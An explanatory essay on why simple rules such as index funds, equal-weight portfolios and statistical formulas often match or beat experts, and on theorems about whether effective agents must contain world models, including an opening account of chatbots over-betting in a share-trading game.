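The standard chatbots bet between seven and twelve times their wealth on shares in an average round. At eleven times, a move of just over 9% in the wrong direction wipes a player out, and the US market has moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000. A common rule of thumb, the Merton share, sets the amount of risk to take as the expected return per unit of risk divided by a number for how much the investor dislikes risk. Elm Wealth had told the models to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor. For that investor, the rule implies daily swings of 7.5% to 15% of wealth, even on a generous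 view of the models' forecasting skill. The models' actual swings were about 20% to 40%.

Betting too much can turn a good forecaster into a loser, because losses compound. If you lose half your money you need to double what is left to get back to where you started. A rough formula for the long-run growth rate is the average return minus half its variance. The more powerful version of Gemini made 8.3% on an average day, but with a standard deviation of 53.3%, so its growth rate was

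0.083 − 0.533²/2 ≈ −0.06

or a loss of about 6% a day. It picked the right direction more often than not and still lost nearly half its money.

In a sense, the chatbots already knew how to size their bets. When Elm Wealth asked them to bet on a biased coin, all four gave excellent answers using the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to stake when the odds are in your favour. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the formula gives a stake of 20% of your money on heads. The same reasoning applied to the bets on shares, but the models didn't use it. The firm then told them to "read" its founders' book on how much to invest, and repeated the game, using more powerful versions of the models where it could. Gemini's average bet on shares fell from 14.6 times its wealth to 3.3 times, and it finished with $1.3 million instead of $530,000, though its forecasts were hardly any better. Like the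 fund managers on the day of an earnings announcement, the chatbots did better once something directed them to knowledge they already had.

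## Why can a rule that understands nothing beat an expert?

A rule that contains no model of its domain can use knowledge other people have gathered. It may have no quantities to estimate from limited data, so it avoids estimation errors. It also gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, which people often fail to do. An index fund has all three advantages, but each can exist without the others. For example, no market price combines what people know about a patient's chances of recovery, yet simple formulas often predict patients' outcomes at least as accurately as the clinicians who examine them.

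### Using other people's research

Suppose a drug company's main product fails its trial. Analysts who follow the company sell, and the share price falls from $50 to $20. If an index fund buys shares the next morning, it pays $20, even if nobody at the fund knows the drug exists.

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), built the standard model of this process. Traders can hold a safe asset or a risky one, whose return is

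u = θ + ε

Traders can pay a cost c for research that reveals θ, but nobody can know ε in advance. Uninformed traders, who don't pay, see only the price. When θ is high, informed traders buy and push up the price, so the others can infer from a high price that θ is probably high. They can't be sure, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price may only mean that little of it is for sale.

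Research becomes less profitable as more people do it. The price then gives away more of what they find, and there are fewer uninformed traders to profit from. The market settles where the two groups are equally well off after the informed traders have paid for their research. At that point the squared correlation between the price and θ, which would be 1 if the price revealed everything, is

ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

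where a measures how much traders dislike risk and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If n is 1 and a times c is 0.1, the price reveals about 78% of what the informed traders know. If research costs half as much, it reveals about 89%. So if AI makes it cheaper to study companies, this model implies that people who do no research at all will get better prices.

Prices can't reveal everything, though. If they did, informed traders would gain nothing from their research and would stop paying for it. Prices would then reveal nothing, and the first person to do research would profit. Grossman and Stiglitz show that this is why a market with fully revealing prices has no equilibrium. The same reasoning suggests that if everyone bought index funds, studying companies would become profitable again. It might not take many people to keep prices accurate. In the model, as research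 yields more precise information, prices come closer to revealing all of it while the share of traders who buy it falls towards zero.

The uninformed traders in the model draw conclusions from prices. An index fund doesn't even do that, and only needs prices to be roughly right when it buys. The model therefore explains how the fund can do about as well as the experts, but not why it should do better, because the informed traders in the model earn back what they spend.

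There is little sign so far that indexing has left the market short of research. By Morningstar's count, American index funds overtook active funds in assets around the end of 2023. If too few people were studying companies by then, the remaining analysts should have found bargains, but 2025 was one of the worst years on record for active large-company funds. This is a weak test because the managers who lost clients to index funds may have been the ones who knew least.

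### Where a skilled manager's profits go

A fund's clients can do badly even if its manager understands companies well. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, explain this with a model in which investing gets harder as a fund grows. A large fund runs out of good ideas and pushes prices against itself when it trades. What clients earn above the index is

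the manager's advantage on the first dollar − trading and research costs per dollar − the fee

Suppose a manager has an advantage of 6.5% a year on the first dollar and charges a 1.5% fee. Costs are 1% of a $100 million fund, and that percentage rises in proportion to the fund's size. At $100 million, her clients expect to beat the index by 4 percentage points, so more money comes in. At $500 million, costs reach 5%, her clients expect only to match the index, and new money stops coming in. A manager with an advantage of 2.5% and the same fee and costs reaches that point at $100 million. Both managers' clients get the same return, but the first manager collects $7.5 million a year in fees and the second $1.5 million.

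Investors in the model don't know which managers are skilled, so they judge them by their returns. After a good year they raise their estimate of the manager and add money until the expected advantage is gone. Funds that did well therefore don't keep doing well, even though some managers are better than others. This makes the finding that winning funds rarely repeat weaker evidence that managers succeed by luck rather than knowledge, because we would also expect it if some managers were skilled and investors responded to their skill.

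Berk and Green set their model to match how long American funds survive and how much money follows good returns. With those settings, about 80% of managers have an advantage on their first dollar that exceeds their fee. That figure comes from the model, which they fitted partly by eye, not from measurement. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles what happens when investment returns push a fund away from its best size.

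The model also predicts that clients will match the index on average, but they have mostly trailed it. Perhaps investors leave poor funds more slowly than the model assumes. But in 2015 Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated the dollar value that managers extract from markets. They multiplied each fund's advantage before fees by its size and found that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year. On that evidence, managers as a group know something useful, even though an index fund can beat most of their funds.

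All of this depends on competition. An analyst's discovery loses its value once other people trade on it, but a disease does not become harder to predict when more doctors study it. We need a different argument to explain why simple rules do well in medicine or weather forecasting.

### Rules with nothing to estimate

Two bakers have to predict how many rye loaves their shop's customers will want tomorrow. Demand averages 12 loaves a day, with a standard deviation of 6. One baker always predicts 10, and the other predicts the average of the last few days' demand. Which baker predicts better depends on how many days the second one averages.

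Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction into parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction across all the samples of data it might have received. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. It is 36 for both bakers, so it doesn't affect which of them does better.

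The first baker has a bias of 2 and a variance of 0, because her prediction never changes. Her error, apart from noise, is 2² + 0 = 4. The second baker has no bias, so his error is just his variance. If he averages four days of sales, his error is 36/4 = 9, which is worse than hers even though she ignores the sales. If he averages 16 days, his error falls to 36/16 = 2.25, which is better than hers. The two methods tie at nine days.

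In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days and tested them on the other days. More flexible curves fitted the 30 days more closely. But predictions improved only up to a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree four, and then got worse, because the more flexible curves were bending to follow days that just happened to be warm or cold. In an artificial example where the true curve was a cubic, a quadratic predicted better than a polynomial of degree ten. Only the degree-ten polynomial could match the cubic's shape, but 30 noisy observations were too few for it to do so.

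Choosing a portfolio is an acute case of this problem. In the 1950s, Harry Markowitz worked out how to calculate the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. The calculation needs the expected return and variance of every asset, and the covariance of every pair. That is 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. Investors have to estimate them from past returns, and the calculation then puts the most money into the assets that the estimates make look better than they are.

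The simplest alternative is to divide the money equally among the N assets, which economists call the 1/N rule. Like an index fund, it requires no estimates, but it ignores the companies' sizes. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared it with 14 optimising methods on seven sets of data, judging each method on returns that came after the data it had used. None of the 14 consistently beat 1/N. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they calculated that the basic Markowitz method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Researchers typically give it 60 or 120 months of data in such tests.

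The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has popularised this result by telling readers that the mathematics will start to pay off in about 500 years. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that the research is less clear-cut than this story suggests, and later work supports him. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. It tested 12 of the rival methods on six data sets, using the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk. The rival was significantly better than 1/N in 19 of the 72 comparisons, against only five in the original study. About seven such wins would be likely by chance at the loosest threshold used. Still, no method was significantly better than 1/N on all six data sets.

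Their results for American industries show how much the amount of data matters. The basic Markowitz method had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.06 when it used the previous ten years of returns for each decision, compared with 0.22 for 1/N. Its estimates were so unstable that an investor who followed them would have traded 154 times the value of the portfolio in an average month. When the method instead used all the returns since 1982, its ratio rose to 0.39. So it needed decades of data rather than centuries to beat 1/N, at least with only 11 assets. Li, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, tested 13 rival methods on more than 6,000 sampled datasets and again found none that consistently beat 1/N, though a new method he proposes did significantly better.

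Gigerenzer and Brighton make a similar case for everyday rules of thumb. With "tallying", a person counts the points in favour of each option and ignores how important each point is. With "take-the-best", they check clues in order of reliability and stop at the first one that separates the options. To guess which of two cities is larger, they might check whether only one has a football team in the top league and, if so, choose that city.

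Both rules have done surprisingly well against multiple regression, the standard statistical method for giving each clue its best weight. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison on 20 sets of data, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the cases it had seen better than either rule but predicted new cases worse. Regression used 7.7 clues on average, while take-the-best used 2.4. Take-the-best also beat neural networks and other complex methods at every sample size when a later reanalysis tested them only on new cities. The original study had seemed to show that the complex methods overtook take-the-best once they had enough examples, but it had tested the methods partly on the same cities it had trained them on.

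Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that how well a rule works depends on how well it matches the particular environment, so these results don't show that simple rules are better in general. Early research suggested that tallying does well when the outcome is hard to predict, when there are no more than about ten cases per clue, and when the clues overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an artificial environment in which take-the-best lost to a more complicated version of itself.

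The argument is weaker for the largest AI systems, which learn from enormous amounts of data. Very flexible models also don't always have high variance. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described "double descent", in which prediction errors rise as a model becomes more flexible, as with the London temperatures, but fall again once it grows far beyond the size needed to fit its training data perfectly. So having nothing to estimate is a strong advantage when data are scarce and noisy, as in the stock market, but a much weaker one in a domain like chess, where a program can generate as many games as it needs.

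### Giving the same answer twice

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of predicting things such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a patient would respond to treatment. In the clinical method, an expert uses judgment to make a prediction from information about the person. In the statistical method, a clerk could put the same information into a formula or table and read off the answer. Meehl found 16 to 20 studies that compared the two, depending on how strictly they were selected. In all but one, the statistical method was about as accurate as the clinical method or more so. Meehl admits the "defects and ambiguities" of these studies in his conclusion, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

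There is much more evidence now. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the formula in the same studies as almost always equal or superior, which is accurate but makes the typical margin sound larger than it was. Even a tie is remarkable, because the formulas contained no theory of the people they described and cost almost nothing to use.

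One reason is that experts are inconsistent. A radiologist may read the same image differently the second time, and a tired interviewer may mark down an applicant she would have liked in the morning. We can measure how much this matters by itself by comparing an expert with a formula that weighs the evidence as the expert does, but does so the same way every time. Lewis Goldberg made this comparison in 1970, using the judgments of 29 clinicians who had decided from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out the weights that best described how that clinician used the scores. The resulting formulas reproduced the clinicians' systematic mistakes, but most were still slightly more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the same weights to every patient.

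The improvement was small, so inconsistency can't be the whole explanation. Experts also give facts the wrong weights, but the right weights matter less than one might expect. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes reported that formulas with equal weights, and even with random weights, often predicted better than experts. In one example, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students correlated at only 0.19 with the ratings faculty gave the same students some years later. An equally weighted sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated at 0.48. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that distinguished listeners at conferences told Dawes such results were "impossible."

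A rule with equal weights has both advantages, because it is perfectly consistent and has no weights to estimate. But consistency helps only if the rule is roughly right, since someone who predicts that every prisoner will break parole is also perfectly consistent.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case where one should ignore the formula. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema from facts such as age and introversion. It gives Professor X a 90% chance of going tonight, but then the sociologist learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now abandon the equation's prediction, even though nothing in its data supports doing so, because broken legs are so rare that the sample of several hundred people didn't include one.

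A person who understands what going to the cinema involves can work out what a broken leg would prevent without having seen any examples. Being able to answer this kind of "what if things were different?" question indicates understanding. The equation has no term for a broken leg, so its prediction would not change. An obvious remedy is to let experts override the equation whenever they know something it leaves out.

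But experts treat too many cases as broken legs. Suppose a formula is right in 800 cases out of 1,000, and ten of its mistakes involve a real broken leg. An expert reverses the formula's answer in all ten, and in 90 other cases that seem special to her but are not. The formula would have been right in about 73 of those 90. She corrects 27 mistakes and introduces 73 new ones, so only about 754 final answers are right, even though she caught every broken leg. When there are just two possible answers, overrides help only if they are right more than half the time, which is harder when the formula is better.

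Studies have mostly found what we would expect from this arithmetic. In a 1989 review of the early research, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who could see a formula's answer and choose whether to use it tended to do better than they had on their own, but worse than if they had always accepted it.

More recent studies have looked at decisions with real consequences. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, but managers who more often hired against its recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) examined American judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation about bail. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most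 of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

Business forecasters have had more success. Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose planners could adjust their software's figures. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help and small ones often did harm, probably because planners made large ones when they knew something definite, such as that a promotion was about to start, and small ones when a number merely looked wrong to them. Downward adjustments also worked better than upward ones, which suggests that wishful thinking influenced some of the upward ones.

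Meehl's example has two features that help to explain this pattern. Anyone can verify that a leg is broken, and its effect on a trip to the cinema is almost certain. A clinician's sense that a patient is unusually motivated has neither feature. It seems sensible to override a good formula only when it omits a definite fact that would clearly change the answer, and to record the outcome.

### Where the understanding is

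People chose the inputs to the formulas in these studies. Somebody decided that an applicant's grades were relevant and that higher grades should count in her favour. Even when Dawes used random weights, he randomised only their size and fixed in advance whether each fact counted for or against. If he had randomised the direction too, the formulas would have been useless on average. A program that learns the direction from data alone can get it wrong. For example, one that predicted deaths from pneumonia learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk.

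Dawes described a study that separates two parts of an expert's work: recognising individual features and combining them into an overall judgement. A doctor examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died of it. He rated several features of each biopsy and then gave an overall rating of how severe the disease was. His overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients would live, but a formula that combined his ratings of the individual features did. The formula was better than the doctor at combining the features, but it relied on his ability to recognise them under a microscope. It would therefore be misleading to say that a rule with no understanding had beaten an expert here.

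Sometimes a rule works because of its surroundings. Todd and Gigerenzer argue in *Environments That Make Us Smart* that simple rules are accurate because they exploit how information is structured in the places where people use them. An index fund is an extreme case because it operates in a market where thousands of analysts are trying to set the right price.

A rule can succeed without anyone having understood the domain. Nobody designed the cuckoo chick's behaviour. The Talmud's advice to keep a third of one's wealth in land, a third in goods and a third in cash is a version of the 1/N rule, and it predates the theory of estimation error by many centuries. Renaissance Technologies traded on patterns that its staff often couldn't explain. If people try enough rules and drop the ones that fail, they can end up with a good rule that nobody understands.

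But they won't be able to tell when the rule will stop working, except by waiting for it to fail. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how a baseball player can catch a high ball by fixing his eyes on it and running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. He doesn't need to know the ball's speed, its spin or the strength of the wind. But this version of the rule works only if the ball is already high in the air, and the rule doesn't include that condition. The player has to recognise it himself, and use a different rule when the ball is still rising.

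## Is there a proof that an effective agent must contain a model of its domain?

The baseball player who keeps his eyes on the ball can adjust as he runs, so he doesn't need to work out where it will land. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that worked in much the same way. In one of them, the first layer of control kept the robot from bumping into things, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places its sensors had picked out, all without a map of the room. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks argued that all intelligent behaviour could come from such loops of sensing and acting, because an agent that can keep looking at the world doesn't need an internal model of it.

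Some researchers have tried to prove that an effective agent must contain a model of its domain. Index funds and simple formulas are effective without one, but a proof could still show that some level of ability requires one. The most famous attempt, from 1970, proves much less than the claim in its title. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a much better proof, but it applies only to agents that can reach many different goals, including goals with several steps.

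### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is about regulators, meaning anything that keeps a system steady when something disturbs it. Its examples include an airport's control tower and the part of a cow's brain that controls body temperature. Engineers already built models to help design regulators. Conant and Ashby wanted to show that making a model was necessary, and that the brain, which regulates the conditions its owner needs to survive, must also work by forming models.

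In their set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. On a cold day, for example, a boiler might run at full power and keep a room at 20 degrees. The best regulator produces outcomes with the lowest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If a room is equally likely to be warm or cold, the entropy is 1 bit. If it is warm three days out of four, the entropy is 0.81 bits, and if it is warm every day, zero.

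According to the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each state of the system. Suppose that on cold days a regulator sometimes runs the boiler and sometimes closes the shutters, and the two responses lead to different temperatures. One of these temperatures is at least as common as the other over the whole year. If the regulator always produced that one on cold days, its outcomes would be less varied, so it can't have been the best regulator. All the responses that a best regulator gives to the same state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so the simplest best regulator follows a rule with one response for each state. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model, because the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

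Conant and Ashby's theorem has several problems as a proof that regulators need models. The paper's title refers to every good regulator, but the theorem covers only the simplest ones. They admit this, and describe the others as "unnecessarily complex".

A worse problem is that a rule with one response for each state can give the same response to every state. Suppose a building is so well insulated that one boiler setting keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather. A boiler jammed at that setting is then a best regulator, and by this definition also a model of the weather. Richens and colleagues make this objection and conclude that a fixed rule of response is no real evidence of a model.

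A regulator can also achieve low entropy and still fail. If a broken boiler leaves a building at the same freezing temperature every day, the entropy of the temperature is zero. Conant and Ashby's proof uses only entropy, although they begin with a more natural idea of regulation, in which the regulator has to produce a good outcome, as when a hunter hits a pheasant.

*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) makes a more general objection. It applies both to Conant and Ashby's theorem and to the internal model principle, a related result in control theory about what a controller must contain to cancel out disturbances. Thobani argues that both results define an internal model so loosely that systems without one meet the definition. In his view, a real model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent must be able to use those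 predictions to guide its behaviour. A rule such as "if it is cold, run the boiler" is a policy that contains no prediction, and calling it a model assumes what Conant and Ashby set out to prove.

### Two ways to repair it

In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a version of the theorem with a stricter notion of a model. In his version, the regulator receives information in two stages. It first receives information about the system and has to store a summary, because it won't have access to that information again. It receives its task only after it has stored the summary.

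Suppose a scout surveys a valley in the morning and writes a note for her commander, who will learn in the evening whether to attack, retreat or make camp. If she knew the order would be to retreat, she could write "use the north road". Because she doesn't know the order, her note has to include everything she has learned that might matter for any of the three. Wentworth shows that if the possible tasks are varied enough, a summary like hers that contains nothing unnecessary must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the states of the system. The tasks are varied enough if, whenever two sets of probabilities differ, at least one task calls for a different action under each.

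This is much closer to what people mean by a model, though it describes only the system's probable state, not how the regulator's actions will change it. The regulator has to store facts because it has many possible tasks, whereas it could store just an instruction if it had one known task.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but they treat the model as something that an observer attributes to the regulator. The observer decides which conditions count as good, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. An agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good conditions that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it.

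The observer can then describe the agent as having beliefs. Suppose a room is always between 19 and 24 degrees when its thermostat has the heating on, and between 20 and 25 when it has the heating off. We can say that the thermostat "believes" the temperature is in the first range when the heating is on and in the second when it is off. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always change consistently, in the sense that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every condition that is still possible given the old belief, the action and the reading.

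This theorem applies to every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, however complicated the door's movements are. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. They contrast it with the model we would attribute to a detective, who eliminates suspects as she finds clues. Most of the systems that interest them fall between these two, including the simple robots that seem to do their jobs without any model.

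They don't share Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone who designs a regulator must begin by building a model. They also stress that different observers could attribute different beliefs to the same machine. Their theorem is therefore compatible with Brooks's view. It is true of every good regulator because it requires so little, and we can't use it to tell which regulators contain anything we would call knowledge of their domain.

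### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what an agent must contain if it can reach a wide range of goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in and always has at least two actions to choose from. In a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities. P is one of these probabilities, the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state.

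A simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent may have to reach several of these simple goals in order, as sub-goals of a larger one, and it may have a choice between sequences. The researchers' example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. If the repair takes 12 steps and reporting the fault takes one, the depth is 12.

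The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible agent. If the best possible robot would succeed in 80% of attempts at some goal, a robot with a δ of 0.1 must succeed in at least 72%. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It assumes nothing about how the agent works or was trained.

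The conclusion is that the agent's choices are enough to work out every one of the probabilities, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A single procedure does this for every such agent in every such environment. Its only input is the agent's policy, which is what the agent would do for each goal.

### How to read probabilities from choices

Suppose a robot works in a building with a stiff door, which opens with probability P when the robot pushes it. An investigator wants to find P without watching the robot push the door. She gives it a goal that it can reach in either of two ways:

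- turn left now, then push the door on 20 separate visits and have it open at most k times
- turn right now, then push the door on 20 separate visits and have it open more than k times

The robot's first turn commits it to one of these. She asks which way it would turn for each whole number k from 0 to 20.

If P is 0.3, the number of times the door opens follows a binomial distribution with an average of 6. When k is 5, turning left gives the robot a 42% chance of success and turning right gives it 58%. When k is 6, turning left gives it 61% and turning right 39%. The best possible robot therefore turns right for every k up to 5 and left from 6 onwards. The investigator divides the k at which the robot switches, 6, by 20 and gets 0.3, the value of P.

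A robot's mistakes can make the estimate less precise. With a δ of 0.1, the robot still has to switch at 6, because the worse option is never within 10% of the better one. With a δ of 0.3, it may turn left when k is 5, since 42% is just over seven-tenths of 58%, and the investigator might then estimate P as 0.25. More visits make the estimate more precise. Each visit adds two sub-goals, reaching the door and getting the right result, so a goal with 20 visits and the first turn has a depth of 41.

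A fixed response was enough in Conant and Ashby's theorem, but it isn't enough here. If the robot always turned left, it would succeed when k is 0 only if the door stayed shut 20 times in a row, which happens less than once in a thousand attempts. Turning right would almost certainly have worked. To do well at all these goals, the robot has to turn the correct way for each k, and the investigator can work out P from those turns. The investigator can then repeat the procedure for each action, state and possible next state to recover the whole model and use it to simulate the building.

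The table shows the largest possible error when P is 0.5, which is the hardest case.

| Failure rate | n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| δ = 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have an accurate model if it does so for very deep goals. The model's error shrinks with the square root of the depth, so it is about ten times smaller when the goals are a hundred times as deep. A more careful calculation shows that the error shrinks faster when the agent rarely fails.

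Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, n is 50 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still treat the event as impossible. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a competent agent knows about rare events like Meehl's broken leg, unless its goals are very deep or it hardly ever fails.

### A test with 20 states

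Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount, and then used the method to recover the probabilities from the agents' choices.

| Experience of the agents | Average error, goals of depth 10 | Average error, goals of depth 600 |
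|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 steps | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals barely helped with the least experienced agents, presumably because those agents had little knowledge to recover. The error of 0.031 is about as low as one could hope for. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent with 10,000 steps of experience had tried each about 100 times on average, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials typically gives an error of about 0.03.

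The agents didn't meet the theorem's conditions, because all of them failed completely at some goals. The procedure still worked, since the agents did well on average. This matters for real systems, which probably can't reach some goals at all.

However, these agents already had explicit models. Each had estimated the probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The recovery procedure had no access to those estimates, so the test shows that it can find a model from behaviour alone. The test doesn't show that an agent without an explicit model would have a hidden one. The support for that comes from the proof itself and from experiments on trained networks.

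### When only the next step matters

If n is 1, the formula divides by zero, so it sets no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues show in a second theorem that this isn't a weakness of the proof, at least for goals that an agent must reach on its very next step, because an agent can be perfect at all such goals and still reveal nothing about any of the probabilities.

Suppose a doctor has two drugs for a fever and only wants the fever gone by morning. She needs to know which drug works more often, but not whether it works in 90% of cases or 9%. The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same effect. All choices are then equally good, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

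When a goal takes several steps, knowing which action is better is not enough. For example, the doctor might have to choose between a course of three treatments, which all have to work, and an operation that succeeds 70% of the time. If each treatment works 90% of the time, all three will work 73% of the time, and she should choose the treatments. If each works 80% of the time, all three will work only 51% of the time, and she should operate. A single treatment is more reliable than the operation in both cases, so she couldn't choose by knowing only that. This is why an agent needs a model for deeper goals but not for immediate ones.

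### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent mostly can't avoid learning about its environment by choosing at random. The investigator now looks at which way the robot is more likely to turn for each k. If one option is much better than the other, a robot with a low failure rate has to choose it more than half the time.

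The result requires δ to be below one half. A robot that tossed a fair coin before every first turn, and then did as well as possible, would always succeed at least half as often as the best robot, but its turns would reveal nothing. Below that limit, agents that choose at random still reveal a model, but a less precise one. With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, Cifuentes's formula gives them a maximum error of about 0.19 for goals of depth 51 and 0.05 for goals of depth 501, compared with 0.11 and 0.03 for agents that don't.

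Cifuentes thinks it makes sense that randomness should weaken the result, and compares it with algorithms for testing whether a number is prime, where random choices can also replace some understanding. The Miller-Rabin test makes random choices and relies on well-known facts about arithmetic. The AKS test uses no randomness but depends on deeper mathematics.

He also extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully see, including, surprisingly, one in which every state looks the same. The theorem holds even there because the investigator's goals don't require any skill at navigating. A robot that can't tell where it is can wander at random and will eventually have pushed the door 20 times, so the only decision that requires knowledge is the first turn.

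Cifuentes points out that this depends on how he states the goals. They refer to the true states of the environment, so an agent can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be perfect without knowing anything about that world. He also gives the agent unlimited time. If slowness were penalized, wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy, and he says the result might be false. A robot or an investor has to act in limited time on what it can see, so the extension to hidden states is weaker support than it first appears for the claim that either must have a model.

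Another of his results makes the original theorem more convincing by using simpler goals. The investigator's goal with 20 visits is really a choice among more than a million sequences, one for each possible order of openings and failures. It would be odd to deny that an agent is generally competent just because it can't handle such a goal. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough, such as

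- turn left now, then have the door open on the next visit
- turn right now, then have the door stay shut on each of the next s visits

If P is 0.3, the door has a 34% chance of staying shut three times in a row and a 24% chance of staying shut four times in a row. The best robot therefore turns right when s is 3 and left when s is 4. From those two choices alone, the investigator can work out that P is between 0.28 and 0.32. Richens and colleagues used goals like these in their experiment, and Cifuentes later proved how quickly the error shrinks as the sequences get longer.

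### Why a change in the environment requires causal knowledge

The probabilities in these theorems are fixed, but in 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had already proved a related result for agents that must cope with distribution shift, a change between the cases a system learned from and the cases it now meets. They showed that an agent that performs perfectly under a large enough range of such changes must have learned an exact causal model of its environment, and that a good but imperfect agent must have learned an approximate one.

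Richens and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment. In their argument, one variable causes another to change within the same time step. Almost any table of how often each combination of their values occurs is consistent with either variable being the cause.

Suppose a security robot works in a building where fires set off an alarm. It knows how often each combination of fire and alarm occurs, such as a fire without an alarm. The same frequencies would fit a building where the alarm starts the fires. As long as nothing changes, the robot can plan equally well in either building, because it needs only the frequencies. If somebody takes the battery out of the alarm, the first building will have as many fires as before, but silence will no longer be a sign of safety. In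 the second building, the fires that the alarm used to start will stop. A robot with time to collect new data could learn the new frequencies, but one that has to act well straight away needs to know whether fires set off the alarm or the alarm starts fires.

This is a version of Woodward's question about what would happen if things were different. The robot can use its table of probabilities to answer some questions of this kind, since the table records what follows from each of the robot's own actions, but not questions about changes that someone else makes to the building. So the theorem about goals supports the claim that a general agent needs a predictive model, and the theorem about changes supports the stronger claim that an adaptable agent needs an explanatory one, at least in the sense that it contains causes.

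### What "contain" means

Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also decline to make "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows. The investigator derives probabilities from the agent's choices, and the agent may have no way to do the same. So the theorem doesn't establish everything that Thobani requires of a model. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, it guarantees accurate predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent can use them as predictions.

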